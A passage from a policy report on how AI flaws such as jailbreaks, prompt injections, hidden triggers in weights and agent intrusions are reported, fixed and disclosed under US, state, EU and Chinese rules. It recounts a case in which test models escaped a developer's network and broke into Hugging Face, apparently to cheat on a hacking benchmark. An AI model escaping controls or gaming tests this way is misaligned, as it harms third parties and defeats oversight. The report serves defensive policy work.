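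Other organisations can report incidents to CISA voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what they submit from public disclosure. In November CISA introduced a more detailed form to ask whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. CISA also asks companies to describe the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour. A company whose own agent accidentally entered someone else's network would therefore have to describe the incident in terms designed for attacks. On 12 November a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

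The second unsettled law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, shields companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share threat indicators with the government or each other. It lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. The latest renewal expires on 11 December 2026, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

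Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had seen little change in sharing despite the uncertainty, though some organisations may have decided not to start sharing. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share but would like Congress to update them.

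The law's definitions cover some AI flaws more clearly than others. Threat indicators include security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control, but the law defines such controls as those that protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A prompt injection that steals files counts as a threat indicator, but a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a biological weapon probably does not, because the chatbot's own system remains secure. Two developers who exchange such a jailbreak might therefore lack protection even if Congress renews the law.

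### State laws for frontier developers

California passed the first of the three state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires them to report any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
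- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Deception is therefore the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone has been hurt.

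The New York and Illinois laws closely resemble California's, and *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* places all three in the same drafting family. The definition of a critical safety incident in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* begins with nearly the same words as California's. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally broader. It covered events, including a critical failure of technical controls, that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak could arguably have qualified. The state amended the Act to follow California's approach before it took effect.

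| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
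| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Agencies can withhold trade secrets and material that could endanger lives | Some information exempt from public records requests |

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the starting date for Illinois. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) names the recipients, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 describes the exemption from public records requests.

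California may share a confidential report with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A developer should therefore assume that federal officials could read anything it files with the state. The public will see much less, mainly anonymised annual summaries that begin in 2027.

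California also accepts reports from members of the public, though its Office of Emergency Services only has to review those from developers. A developer may not use a contract to stop employees who work on safety from telling the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This law does not extend that protection to outside finders who have signed a bug bounty's non-disclosure agreement.

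### The five cases under US law

In case A, the universal jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, the developer doesn't have to tell any authority. None of the three state laws applies unless the jailbreak contributes to a disaster. The finder can report the jailbreak to CERT/CC if the developer doesn't respond, and CERT/CC can also warn other developers whose chatbots have the same flaw.

Case B is a prompt injection that makes an email agent send out a user's files. If a researcher took only invented files from a test account, there is nothing to report. If a stranger took a real customer's files, any duty to report depends on what they contained. The theft of Social Security numbers would normally require a notice to the customer, and the theft of an agency's sensitive documents could start a contractor's 72-hour deadline. A listed company would have to tell investors only if the theft was material,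 and the theft of one customer's files rarely would be.

In case C, the hidden trigger in downloadable weights, the developer has no general duty to report the trigger or warn the people who downloaded the model. An attack on the developer's training systems might count as an incident under the final CIRCIA rule. If the developer planted the trigger and told customers that the model was safe, the customers could sue or complain to consumer protection authorities, but only after discovering the trigger.

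CISA and CERT/CC are best at handling flaws like Case D, an ordinary code bug in software that connects agents to tools. The developer can keep quiet about the bug until attackers exploit it, and often afterwards. But if a researcher reports it to a federal agency that runs the software, the agency must tell CISA, so the government may know about the bug before the developer does.

In case E, an agent breaks into another company's system while carrying out a legitimate task. A very similar incident happened in July 2026. The victim may have to notify its customers or investors, depending on what the agent accessed. The agent's developer probably has no federal duty to report the break-in, and state law would require a report only if the break-in caused disastrous harm or involved the model deceiving its developer.

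### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its internal systems. According to *Policy Pulse*, the agent had taken more than 17,000 recorded actions, collecting login credentials and moving between groups of machines. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was until 21 July, when OpenAI acknowledged responsibility.

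OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. OpenAI had deliberately left out the safety filters that normally block high-risk hacking. The models found a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's system for downloading software packages and used it to reach the open internet. They then combined two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets to break into its systems. According to Hugging Face, the models were trying to cheat on the test.

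California's law was in force but probably did not require a report. Nobody was hurt, and the break-in caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The deception category comes closest to applying because the models got around OpenAI's controls. However, exploiting a software flaw is not clearly deception, and OpenAI could argue that the models did it in an evaluation designed to elicit hacking. A regulator could reply that the test was meant to elicit attacks on practice targets, not an escape from OpenAI's network, but would still have to show that the escape revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

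A stricter deadline would have helped only a little, because deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. According to *Policy Pulse*, OpenAI did not know its agent was running inside Hugging Face. Better monitoring would have addressed that lack of awareness more directly. The day after OpenAI's admission, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommended running such tests without outgoing network connections or working credentials. It also advised developers to monitor whole sequences of actions, since each step of the escape looked unremarkable on its own.

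On 23 July, within two days of OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. It would apply to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to develop a system and earned more than $500 million a year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency, such as a model trying to access its own weights or deceiving safety monitors about its abilities. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

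The bill deals with an important problem, but a shutdown order would have come too late at Hugging Face because the government would not have known whose model to shut down until 21 July. A duty on developers to keep logs that identify their agents, and to check those logs when a victim asks for help, would have made the other powers more useful.

### How the government suspended Claude Fable 5

The government can restrict access to a model without an AI safety law, as its response to Claude Fable 5 a month earlier shows. The Commerce Department responded to the Amazon researchers' jailbreak by using its power over exports. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even within the United States, so the department could bar foreign nationals there from using the model too. Anthropic closed the model to everyone, presumably because it could not reliably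 check its users' nationality.

The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, after about two and a half weeks, according to *Policy Pulse*. It did so at its own discretion, without a published standard for what Anthropic had to prove. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual requirement for public comment and from most ordinary court review, so a developer has few quick ways to challenge one. The 2015 information-sharing law bars governments from using shared threat indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities. But a jailbreak may not count as an indicator, and it is unclear whether the ban would apply to export controls.

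At the government's request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of approved partners. It launched the model publicly on 9 July, after the White House agreed. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Fortune judged this arguably worse than the Fable 5 jailbreak, but GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available.

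Fable 5 showed that one jailbreak report can take a product offline for weeks. A cautious company lawyer could respond by advising developers to limit the number of people who know about a jailbreak, but secrecy about its own records would not have protected Anthropic, because the report came from outside. GPT-5.6 suggests that a developer does better by giving official testers early access and publishing their findings. But the government decided both cases at its discretion, and its prior approval of the GPT-5.6 launch may have mattered more than OpenAI's candour.

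Developers still can't be sure what kind of flaw would lead to another suspension. The June executive order called for a threshold of hacking ability above which a model faces closer government scrutiny, but the tests behind that threshold are classified. Developers would have more reason to report jailbreaks if the government published how severe a flaw must be for it to intervene and promised them time to fix the flaw first.

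### What the federal bills would change

Three broader proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer could also have to report to California or New York.

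The proposals would give the government different ways of learning about flaws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could ask about known jailbreaks. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a dangerous test result without waiting for the company to decide it was a reportable incident. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

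The American Leadership in AI Act, a less prominent bill from Representatives Lieu and Jay Obernolte, would do more for the reporting of ordinary vulnerabilities. According to *Policy Pulse*, it would direct NIST to add AI systems to the National Vulnerability Database and to set up a federal process with CISA for reporting AI vulnerabilities. The idea is sensible, but NIST already receives more entries than it can analyse, so the process would need money and staff. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

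### Lawsuits and written records

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits keeps developers from answering reports, and legal scholars gave a similar warning in 2024. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. If a researcher had emailed the company about that harm and an engineer had replied, the emails would be strong evidence.

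The incentive is real, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer little direct evidence that AI developers act on it, and their main example is Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to xAI. Research on ordinary cybersecurity gives the claim more support. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches and found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report, for fear it would come out in court. AI companies hire similar lawyers and face similar rules of evidence.

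Ignoring reports is also a poor legal strategy. A company can be negligent for missing a danger it should have found, and the researcher's copy of the email can show that it was warned. A jury may be more forgiving of a developer that investigated a jailbreak and fixed it within a week than of one that never answered. Federal courts also generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence. A company is in greater danger if records show that it understood a serious flaw and chose not to fix it.

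Some legislators have proposed limiting liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and later withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic opposed the bill, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

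Supporters of such a shield can argue that no company can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that one enormous judgment could bankrupt a developer that had taken reasonable precautions. A shield might also make engineers less afraid to write down what they find. But injured people would often have no remedy, and developers would have less financial reason to spend on safeguards.

SB 3444 might not encourage developers to keep better records. A developer would lose its protection if it acted recklessly, which usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. An unanswered jailbreak report is good evidence of that, so a cautious lawyer would still prefer that developers not record such reports. The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability did not depend on fault, records of what a developer knew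 would matter less, because victims could win without them.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) already gives companies a limited protection. Courts may not admit as evidence an incident report made under the law, or any document created solely to prepare one, but injured people can still use the company's other records. Congress could extend this rule to voluntary reports of AI flaws. A developer could then warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about a jailbreak without creating new evidence against itself. The finder's original email and the engineers' messages about it should remain available to a court, as they would under this rule, because without them an injured person could rarely prove that the developer had ignored a warning.

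## Fixing the flaw, warning other developers and publishing

After a developer accepts a report, it has to repair the flaw, and the finder has to decide when to publish. Waiting for a fix works well for an ordinary software bug because the developer can release a patch for users to install. A jailbreak or hidden trigger may have no equivalent fix, and other companies' models may have the same flaw without those companies knowing.

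### What counts as a fix

| Case | What the developer can do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A: universal jailbreak | Filter out the text and others like it, or retrain the model to refuse | Variants that get past the repair, and other companies' chatbots |
| B: prompt injection that steals files | Restrict what the agent can send, or make it ask the user first | A model that may still follow hidden instructions but can do less harm |
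| C: hidden trigger in weights | Publish clean weights and warn users | Every copy that people have already downloaded |
| D: bug in agent-connecting software | Release a code patch | Users who have not installed the patch |
| E: agent breaks into another system | Limit the agent's network access and credentials, and monitor what it does | The hole in the other company's system |

A filter is usually the quickest repair for case A because the developer runs the chatbot and can protect every user at once. But a filter that catches more jailbreaks also tends to block more legitimate requests, such as a security team's questions about an attack on its own network. Retraining may work better against variants of the jailbreak, but it takes longer and can change the model's behaviour in other areas.

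In case B, narrower permissions are more reliable than a filter, because a filter has to detect the attack. An agent that needs the user's approval to email a stranger is much harder to exploit, however the attacker words the instructions. This is less convenient for users, and those who have to approve every attachment may start approving them without looking.

Case C has no complete fix, so the developer needs to publicise the problem widely. It can identify the affected files but leave out the trigger phrase, which would help attackers.

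Finders also have trouble checking whether a repair has worked. Project Zero, the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, often has to contact a vendor several times before both sides agree that a bug is gone. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that confirming a fix is especially hard when the code isn't public, as with most hosted models.

The randomness of models makes it even harder to check a fix. Suppose a filter cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 5%. A finder who tries the jailbreak 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.95²⁰) and could wrongly conclude that it no longer works. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the finder would need about 300 failures in a row. Since that many attempts could get an account banned, the finder should ask the developer for permission to retest.

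### Why 90 days suits some flaws better than others

Two of the best-known finders of flaws are shortening the customary 90-day embargo. One of them, Project Zero, had since 2021 given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the patch. It dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026 and now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not a fix exists. It plans to cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

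Silvanovich's main reason is that AI has made attackers more likely to discover the same flaw during the embargo. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret after the patch protects few people. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, which leaves it less time to negotiate over each one.

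Anthropic is making a similar change to its policy for flaws it finds in other people's software. According to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the 30- and 45-day limits described earlier will replace a 90-day window for reports Anthropic sends from January 2027. If a maintainer does not respond, Anthropic will aim to contact a coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will negotiate longer periods for flaws that nobody can repair within the new limits, such as those in critical infrastructure or a technical standard.

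Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. They also feared that engineers would fix bugs with a deadline ahead of more severe ones, and that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline gradually. It still allows rare exceptions. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it has made five in 12 years, including those for Spectre and Meltdown, which are flaws in the design of processors.

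Anthropic's policy gives vendors less time for serious flaws, whereas Project Zero's gives them the same time for every flaw, because severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. Project Zero's approach would work better for jailbreaks, since finders and developers often disagree about how severe a jailbreak is.

A 30-day embargo seems reasonable for case D if the maintainer has the staff to write and test a patch. For case A, it makes sense to set separate dates for announcing the jailbreak and publishing its text. The finder could announce the jailbreak once the developer has blocked it, because a hosted chatbot's users have nothing to install. The text should stay private for longer, since a small change might get it past the filter and it may still work on other chatbots.

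In case B, an embargo should last until the developer has closed the particular route. In case C, secrecy is useful only while the developer prepares clean weights and a warning. In case E, the victim needs to know immediately, and the public can wait until the victim has closed the hole.

Nobody seems to have published average repair times for AI flaws, so there is little evidence about which deadlines are realistic. Most known examples involve ordinary bugs, including some in AI products. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks*, researchers at the security company Novee worked with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, to fix a flaw in February 2026 and published the details on 28 April. Another flaw in the same product remained open for about seven months.

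### The Cursor disclosure of July 2026

In December 2025 the security company Mindgard discovered that Cursor could run a stranger's program as soon as a user opened a folder. Programmers routinely download folders of other people's code. When Cursor opened one on Windows, it searched for Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, in places that included the folder itself. An attacker could put a malicious program there and name it git.exe. Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator, which Cursor opened repeatedly without asking the user. The flaw did not involve the model, so it resembles case D.

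Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* says the company reported the flaw to Cursor's published security address on 15 December and got no confirmation. One of its researchers then asked publicly for a contact. Cursor's head of security eventually said an automated process had failed, and invited Mindgard to submit the report to a private bug bounty. The programme closed the report as out of scope. When Mindgard objected, HackerOne, the company handling the reports, reopened it and reproduced the flaw. Mindgard says it got no reply to its later requests for updates, and it published the details on 14 July 2026 with advice on how users could protect themselves.

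Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) defends the decision on scope. Customers decide which code to bring into the product under what Cursor calls a shared responsibility model. Cursor pointed out that the attack worked only on Windows and only if the folder already contained a malicious git.exe. It also offered a setting called Workspace Trust, which restricts what unfamiliar folders can do. But it admitted that it had not promptly told the researcher its decision, and took responsibility for that.

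Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that a bounty's scope determines who gets paid, not whether customers are safe. It added that Workspace Trust was off by default and, when turned on, disabled the AI features people had bought the product for. Mindgard has the better argument, because a programmer who opens a folder to read the code has not agreed to run it, and makers of several Git tools had already treated similar behaviour as a vulnerability. Cursor's August update also stopped the program from running, which suggests that Cursor could have fixed the flaw much earlier.

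Mindgard's decision to publish is harder to judge. The attack was so simple that anyone could copy it from a short description, but also so simple that attackers could easily have found it themselves. Mindgard had waited more than twice the customary 90 days. Under CERT/CC's 45-day rule, a coordinator could have set a deadline months earlier. A finder in this position should name a publication date in the first message and contact a coordinator if the vendor misses that date.

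Cursor caused a further problem by not announcing the repair properly at first. A customer wrote on Cursor's forum, in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, that press reports quoted a spokesperson as saying the company had addressed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. The customer's own tests also suggested that the malicious program no longer ran. But the customer could not find a statement from Cursor naming a safe version, and the customer's security team had suspended use of the product. Cursor eventually told users, in its August update, to install version 3.13.25 or later.

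The flaw received a CVE identifier. *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), gives its publication date as 17 July, three days after Mindgard's disclosure. MITRE's record, *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and credits Mindgard with finding it.

Users are even less likely to hear about a jailbreak that a developer has fixed. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other model safety problems from its policy on CVE identifiers, so it can block a jailbreak without creating a public record. Users don't need to install anything to get the fix, but businesses that relied on the safeguard may want to know that it failed.

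### Whether embargoes can survive AI-assisted bug finding

Open-source maintainers debated embargoes in April and May 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list. Jeremy Stanley described a seemingly endless flood of AI-assisted reports. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw an AI tool had found, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. He also worried that discussing a secret flaw with a chatbot might add it to the training data of a future model, which could then help someone else find it.

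Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, defended embargoes. He thought the training risk was small because the list's maximum embargo is 14 days, and training a major model takes much longer. He also distinguished flaws that a free model can find on a home computer from those that cost a company tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find. The second kind might stay secret long enough for an embargo to be useful. He thought abandoning embargoes would turn every report into an emergency and interrupt other repairs, without helping maintainers fix anything faster.

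The PHP flaws of 2026 support both Stanley and Dahlman. PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, runs more than 70% of websites. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in it, and another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. This shows that rediscovery is a danger, yet those involved had time to prepare patches and protections. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that the process broke down only at release in October. Companies rushed to install the patches, and many websites went offline as a precaution.

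Some maintainers have turned to quiet fixes instead. Willy Tarreau told the list that he had predicted embargoes would end, and that he now removed unneeded details from his change descriptions before release. Yves-Alexis Perez replied that this also hides security fixes from people who build on the software, who may then fail to pass them on. If Silvanovich is right about how quickly attackers can analyse patches, quiet fixes hide flaws from defenders more than from attackers.

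Greg KH, another participant, expected EU law to help because projects would have to report their security fixes. Ruano Rincón (2026) corrected the date in the same thread, saying that manufacturers' reporting duties would begin in September 2026. But the CRA is unlikely to provide the public list of fixes that Greg KH hoped for, because its reports go to the authorities and do not cover every fix.

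### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI proposed a procedure for critical flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the two-month PHP response that led to it, in which PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while OpenAI, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others helped to prepare protections. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out five stages:

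1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Selected organisations get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, and a security company might write rules to block the attack.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP these included CISA, two White House bodies and international partners.
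4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and service providers.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Maintainers would decide whom to tell early by considering whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant would receive only the information it needs. The group would reconsider its timetable if the flaw leaked, if attackers began to exploit it, or if work on the fix stalled.

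OpenAI has asked for advice on how long embargoes should last and how to balance early notice against the risk of leaks. These are the hardest questions, so the plan is more useful as a checklist than as a set of rules. It also favours large companies because they protect the most people and can afford secure teams, so a small hosting firm may learn of a flaw only when attackers do.

The plan would suit case D if many products used the faulty software. It suits case A less well because no single maintainer can write a fix for five companies' chatbots or decide which company to tell first.

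### FLARE-AI and flaws that several developers share

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a central body that would pass reports of shared flaws to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues designed, is an attempt to build part of that system. They compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, coordinators, researchers and bounty platforms. Longpre and colleagues identified five problems:

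- **Finding a channel:** Many AI researchers did not know which reporting routes existed or which one applied to their flaw.
- **Scope:** Systems accept different flaws and classify them differently. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its security programme.
- **Information:** The forms range from seven fields to 53. Most ask for a model's name but not the version or how the finder reached it, which engineers need to reproduce the flaw.
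- **Sharing:** There is little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when their models could have the same flaw.
- **Illegal material:** Few systems give the guidance on this that finders need, as described earlier.

The form has eight steps, but only six fields are compulsory. A finder with a jailbreak that works on five chatbots would use it as follows:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report.
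2. The finder identifies the affected models and can give contact details.
3. The form asks for a description and, depending on earlier answers, for details such as the harm, how to reproduce the flaw and any plans to publish. It displays company policies that the flaw may violate.
4. The form produces a report that both people and computers can read. It suggests recipients based on the models and the kind of flaw, and the finder chooses among them or downloads the report to send privately.

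FLARE-AI would send technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. It does not store reports by default, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers. But FLARE-AI also makes it easier to send a false report to a dozen companies at once. Security researchers who tried early versions warned that near-identical reports could flood the system.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a demonstration version of their flaw-reporting system on 1 July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says the system delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. CERT/CC is the clearest example. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but they may not all have agreed to take reports. Until the delivery system is complete, a finder should check who has received a report and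 contact the other developers separately.

Reports for CERT/CC go to VINCE, its online platform for coordinating disclosure. Staff review each report and contact the affected companies if it warrants action, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. This could save the finder a day or more of filling in forms. No results yet show whether FLARE-AI increases the number of useful reports or speeds up repairs.

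### How developers share flaws with one another

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has an agreement for sharing information among its members. The agreement, announced in March 2025, covers vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, threats to AI systems, and model capabilities that could endanger the public. A member that learns of a universal jailbreak can therefore use it to warn the others.

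Outsiders know very little about how often members use the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it heavily and publish figures on its use. They also suggest sharing datasets of jailbreaks, which developers could use to train their filters. Even if members do all this, a developer outside the Forum may not hear about a jailbreak that works on its model.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader exchange, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center modelled on existing centres for industries such as banking. It would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Little is publicly known about its progress, and a centre built around infrastructure operators might not handle jailbreaks. CISA had earlier published a voluntary guide to sharing AI security information. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft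 and OpenAI contributed to it, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025).

The government has made more progress with Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that President Trump's June 2026 executive order called for. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it runs on VINCE, accepts reports from anyone and focuses on open-source software. It suits case D, but it is meant to coordinate the use of AI to find and fix software bugs, not to collect reports of flaws in models. When Gold Eagle launched in July, the government did not name the participating companies, although Anthropic had said it would take part. Gold Eagle relies on the legal protections of the 2015 information-sharing law, so another lapse in that law could weaken it.

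Several organisations are competing to do similar work, so a finder may be unsure which to tell. The Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard each run a programme for coordinating open-source vulnerabilities. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which drafted a scheme for sharing AI incidents, had more than 120 members by early August 2026, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. CISA was missing from the White House's AI task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts are concerned its absence could hamper the group's work with operators of critical infrastructure.

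### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation to handle jailbreaks that outsiders find in released models. It would check finders' identities, accept reports all year and grade them against a common standard, with help from specialists. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. After the embargo, the finder could publish and receive credit and a reward. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

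This would spare finders from negotiating with five companies and prevent any single developer from suppressing a report or judging its own safeguards. A reward also gives finders a lawful alternative to selling jailbreaks to criminals, a danger Anthropic has acknowledged. The statistics would show whether an embargo of 30 or 90 days is realistic for jailbreaks.

Participating developers would pay for the rewards, and they could easily afford to. At OpenAI's current rate of $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak, 100 rewards a year would cost $5 million. Expert graders and secure computers would cost extra. Keeping the clearinghouse independent would be harder than funding it, because a developer unhappy with its grades could threaten to stop paying. Fixing contributions several years in advance would reduce that risk. A developer that refused to join could still benefit from the warnings.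 The clearinghouse could withhold them, but that would leave the developer's users exposed.

The antitrust risk seems manageable. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing a jailbreak and a way to block it should also be fairly safe. Developers would run a greater risk if they used the clearinghouse to discuss prices or agree on release dates. Even agreeing on a common reward could be a problem, because competing buyers would be fixing what they pay finders. The clearinghouse should set rewards itself and keep developers' commercial plans out of its meetings. The 2015 law's antitrust protection may not cover jailbreaks, so written guidance from regulators would help.

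Leaks are the hardest problem, because each additional recipient makes one more likely. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak, the chance of a leak would be about 8% with four recipients and 22% with twelve. A shared collection of jailbreaks would be an even better target for thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this danger by not storing reports, but a clearinghouse that hosts training data for filters could not do the same.

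Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan to tell everyone at the same time is fair to competitors but could spread dangerous text to people who don't need it. The clearinghouse could first test the jailbreak on each developer's model, with permission, and send the text only to developers whose models it works on. Government bodies could receive the severity grade, the affected models and the expected repair date, and ask for the text only if they needed it to protect the public.

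## One agent flaw, three sets of deadlines

Suppose an American company called Marlow sells an email agent in China, the EU and the United States. Like any company that sells such a product in all three places, it has to follow three sets of rules at once. Customers install the agent on their own computers, and it relies on a language model that Marlow rents from another developer. Marlow's engineers work in San Francisco, and a subsidiary in Shanghai sells the agent in China. Most of Marlow's EU staff are in Dublin, so its EU reports go to Ireland's national response team.

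A researcher in Boston discovers a flaw like case B, which lets a stranger hide instructions in an email and make the agent send back the user's files. She tests it only on her own accounts, with invented files, and reports it through Marlow's bug bounty at 09:00 on day 0. Marlow takes 20 days to fix the flaw. On day 6 it learns that an attacker is using the flaw against customers.

### The combined timeline

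| When | What happens | Who must hear about it | Content and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 09:00 | The report arrives | Nobody yet, but the RMSV require Marlow to start checking immediately | The bounty's terms stop the researcher from telling others |
| Day 1, 15:00 | Engineers reproduce the attack in 14 of 20 attempts | The model's developer, if the model is partly at fault (RMSV) | How the attack works |
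| Day 2, 09:00 | 48 hours have passed since the report | MIIT, on a cautious reading (RMSV) | Product name, model and version; the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and scope |
| Day 3, 15:00 | 48 hours have passed since confirmation | MIIT, on a lenient reading (RMSV) | The same |
| Day 6, 10:00 | A customer complains that the agent sent a contract to a stranger | Nobody yet, but Marlow must investigate immediately | – |
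| Day 6, 14:00 | Logs show that an attacker took files from 30 customers | Affected customers (CRA); the Chinese authorities, if the attacker took personal data from customers in China (Personal Information Protection Law) | What happened and how to stay safe, without the text of the attack |
| Day 7, 14:00 | 24 hours have passed since the discovery | The Irish team and ENISA (CRA early warning) | That attackers are exploiting a flaw, and where in the EU Marlow sells the agent |
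| Day 8 | Marlow makes the agent ask before it sends any file | Customers, if they need to change anything | How the temporary protection works |
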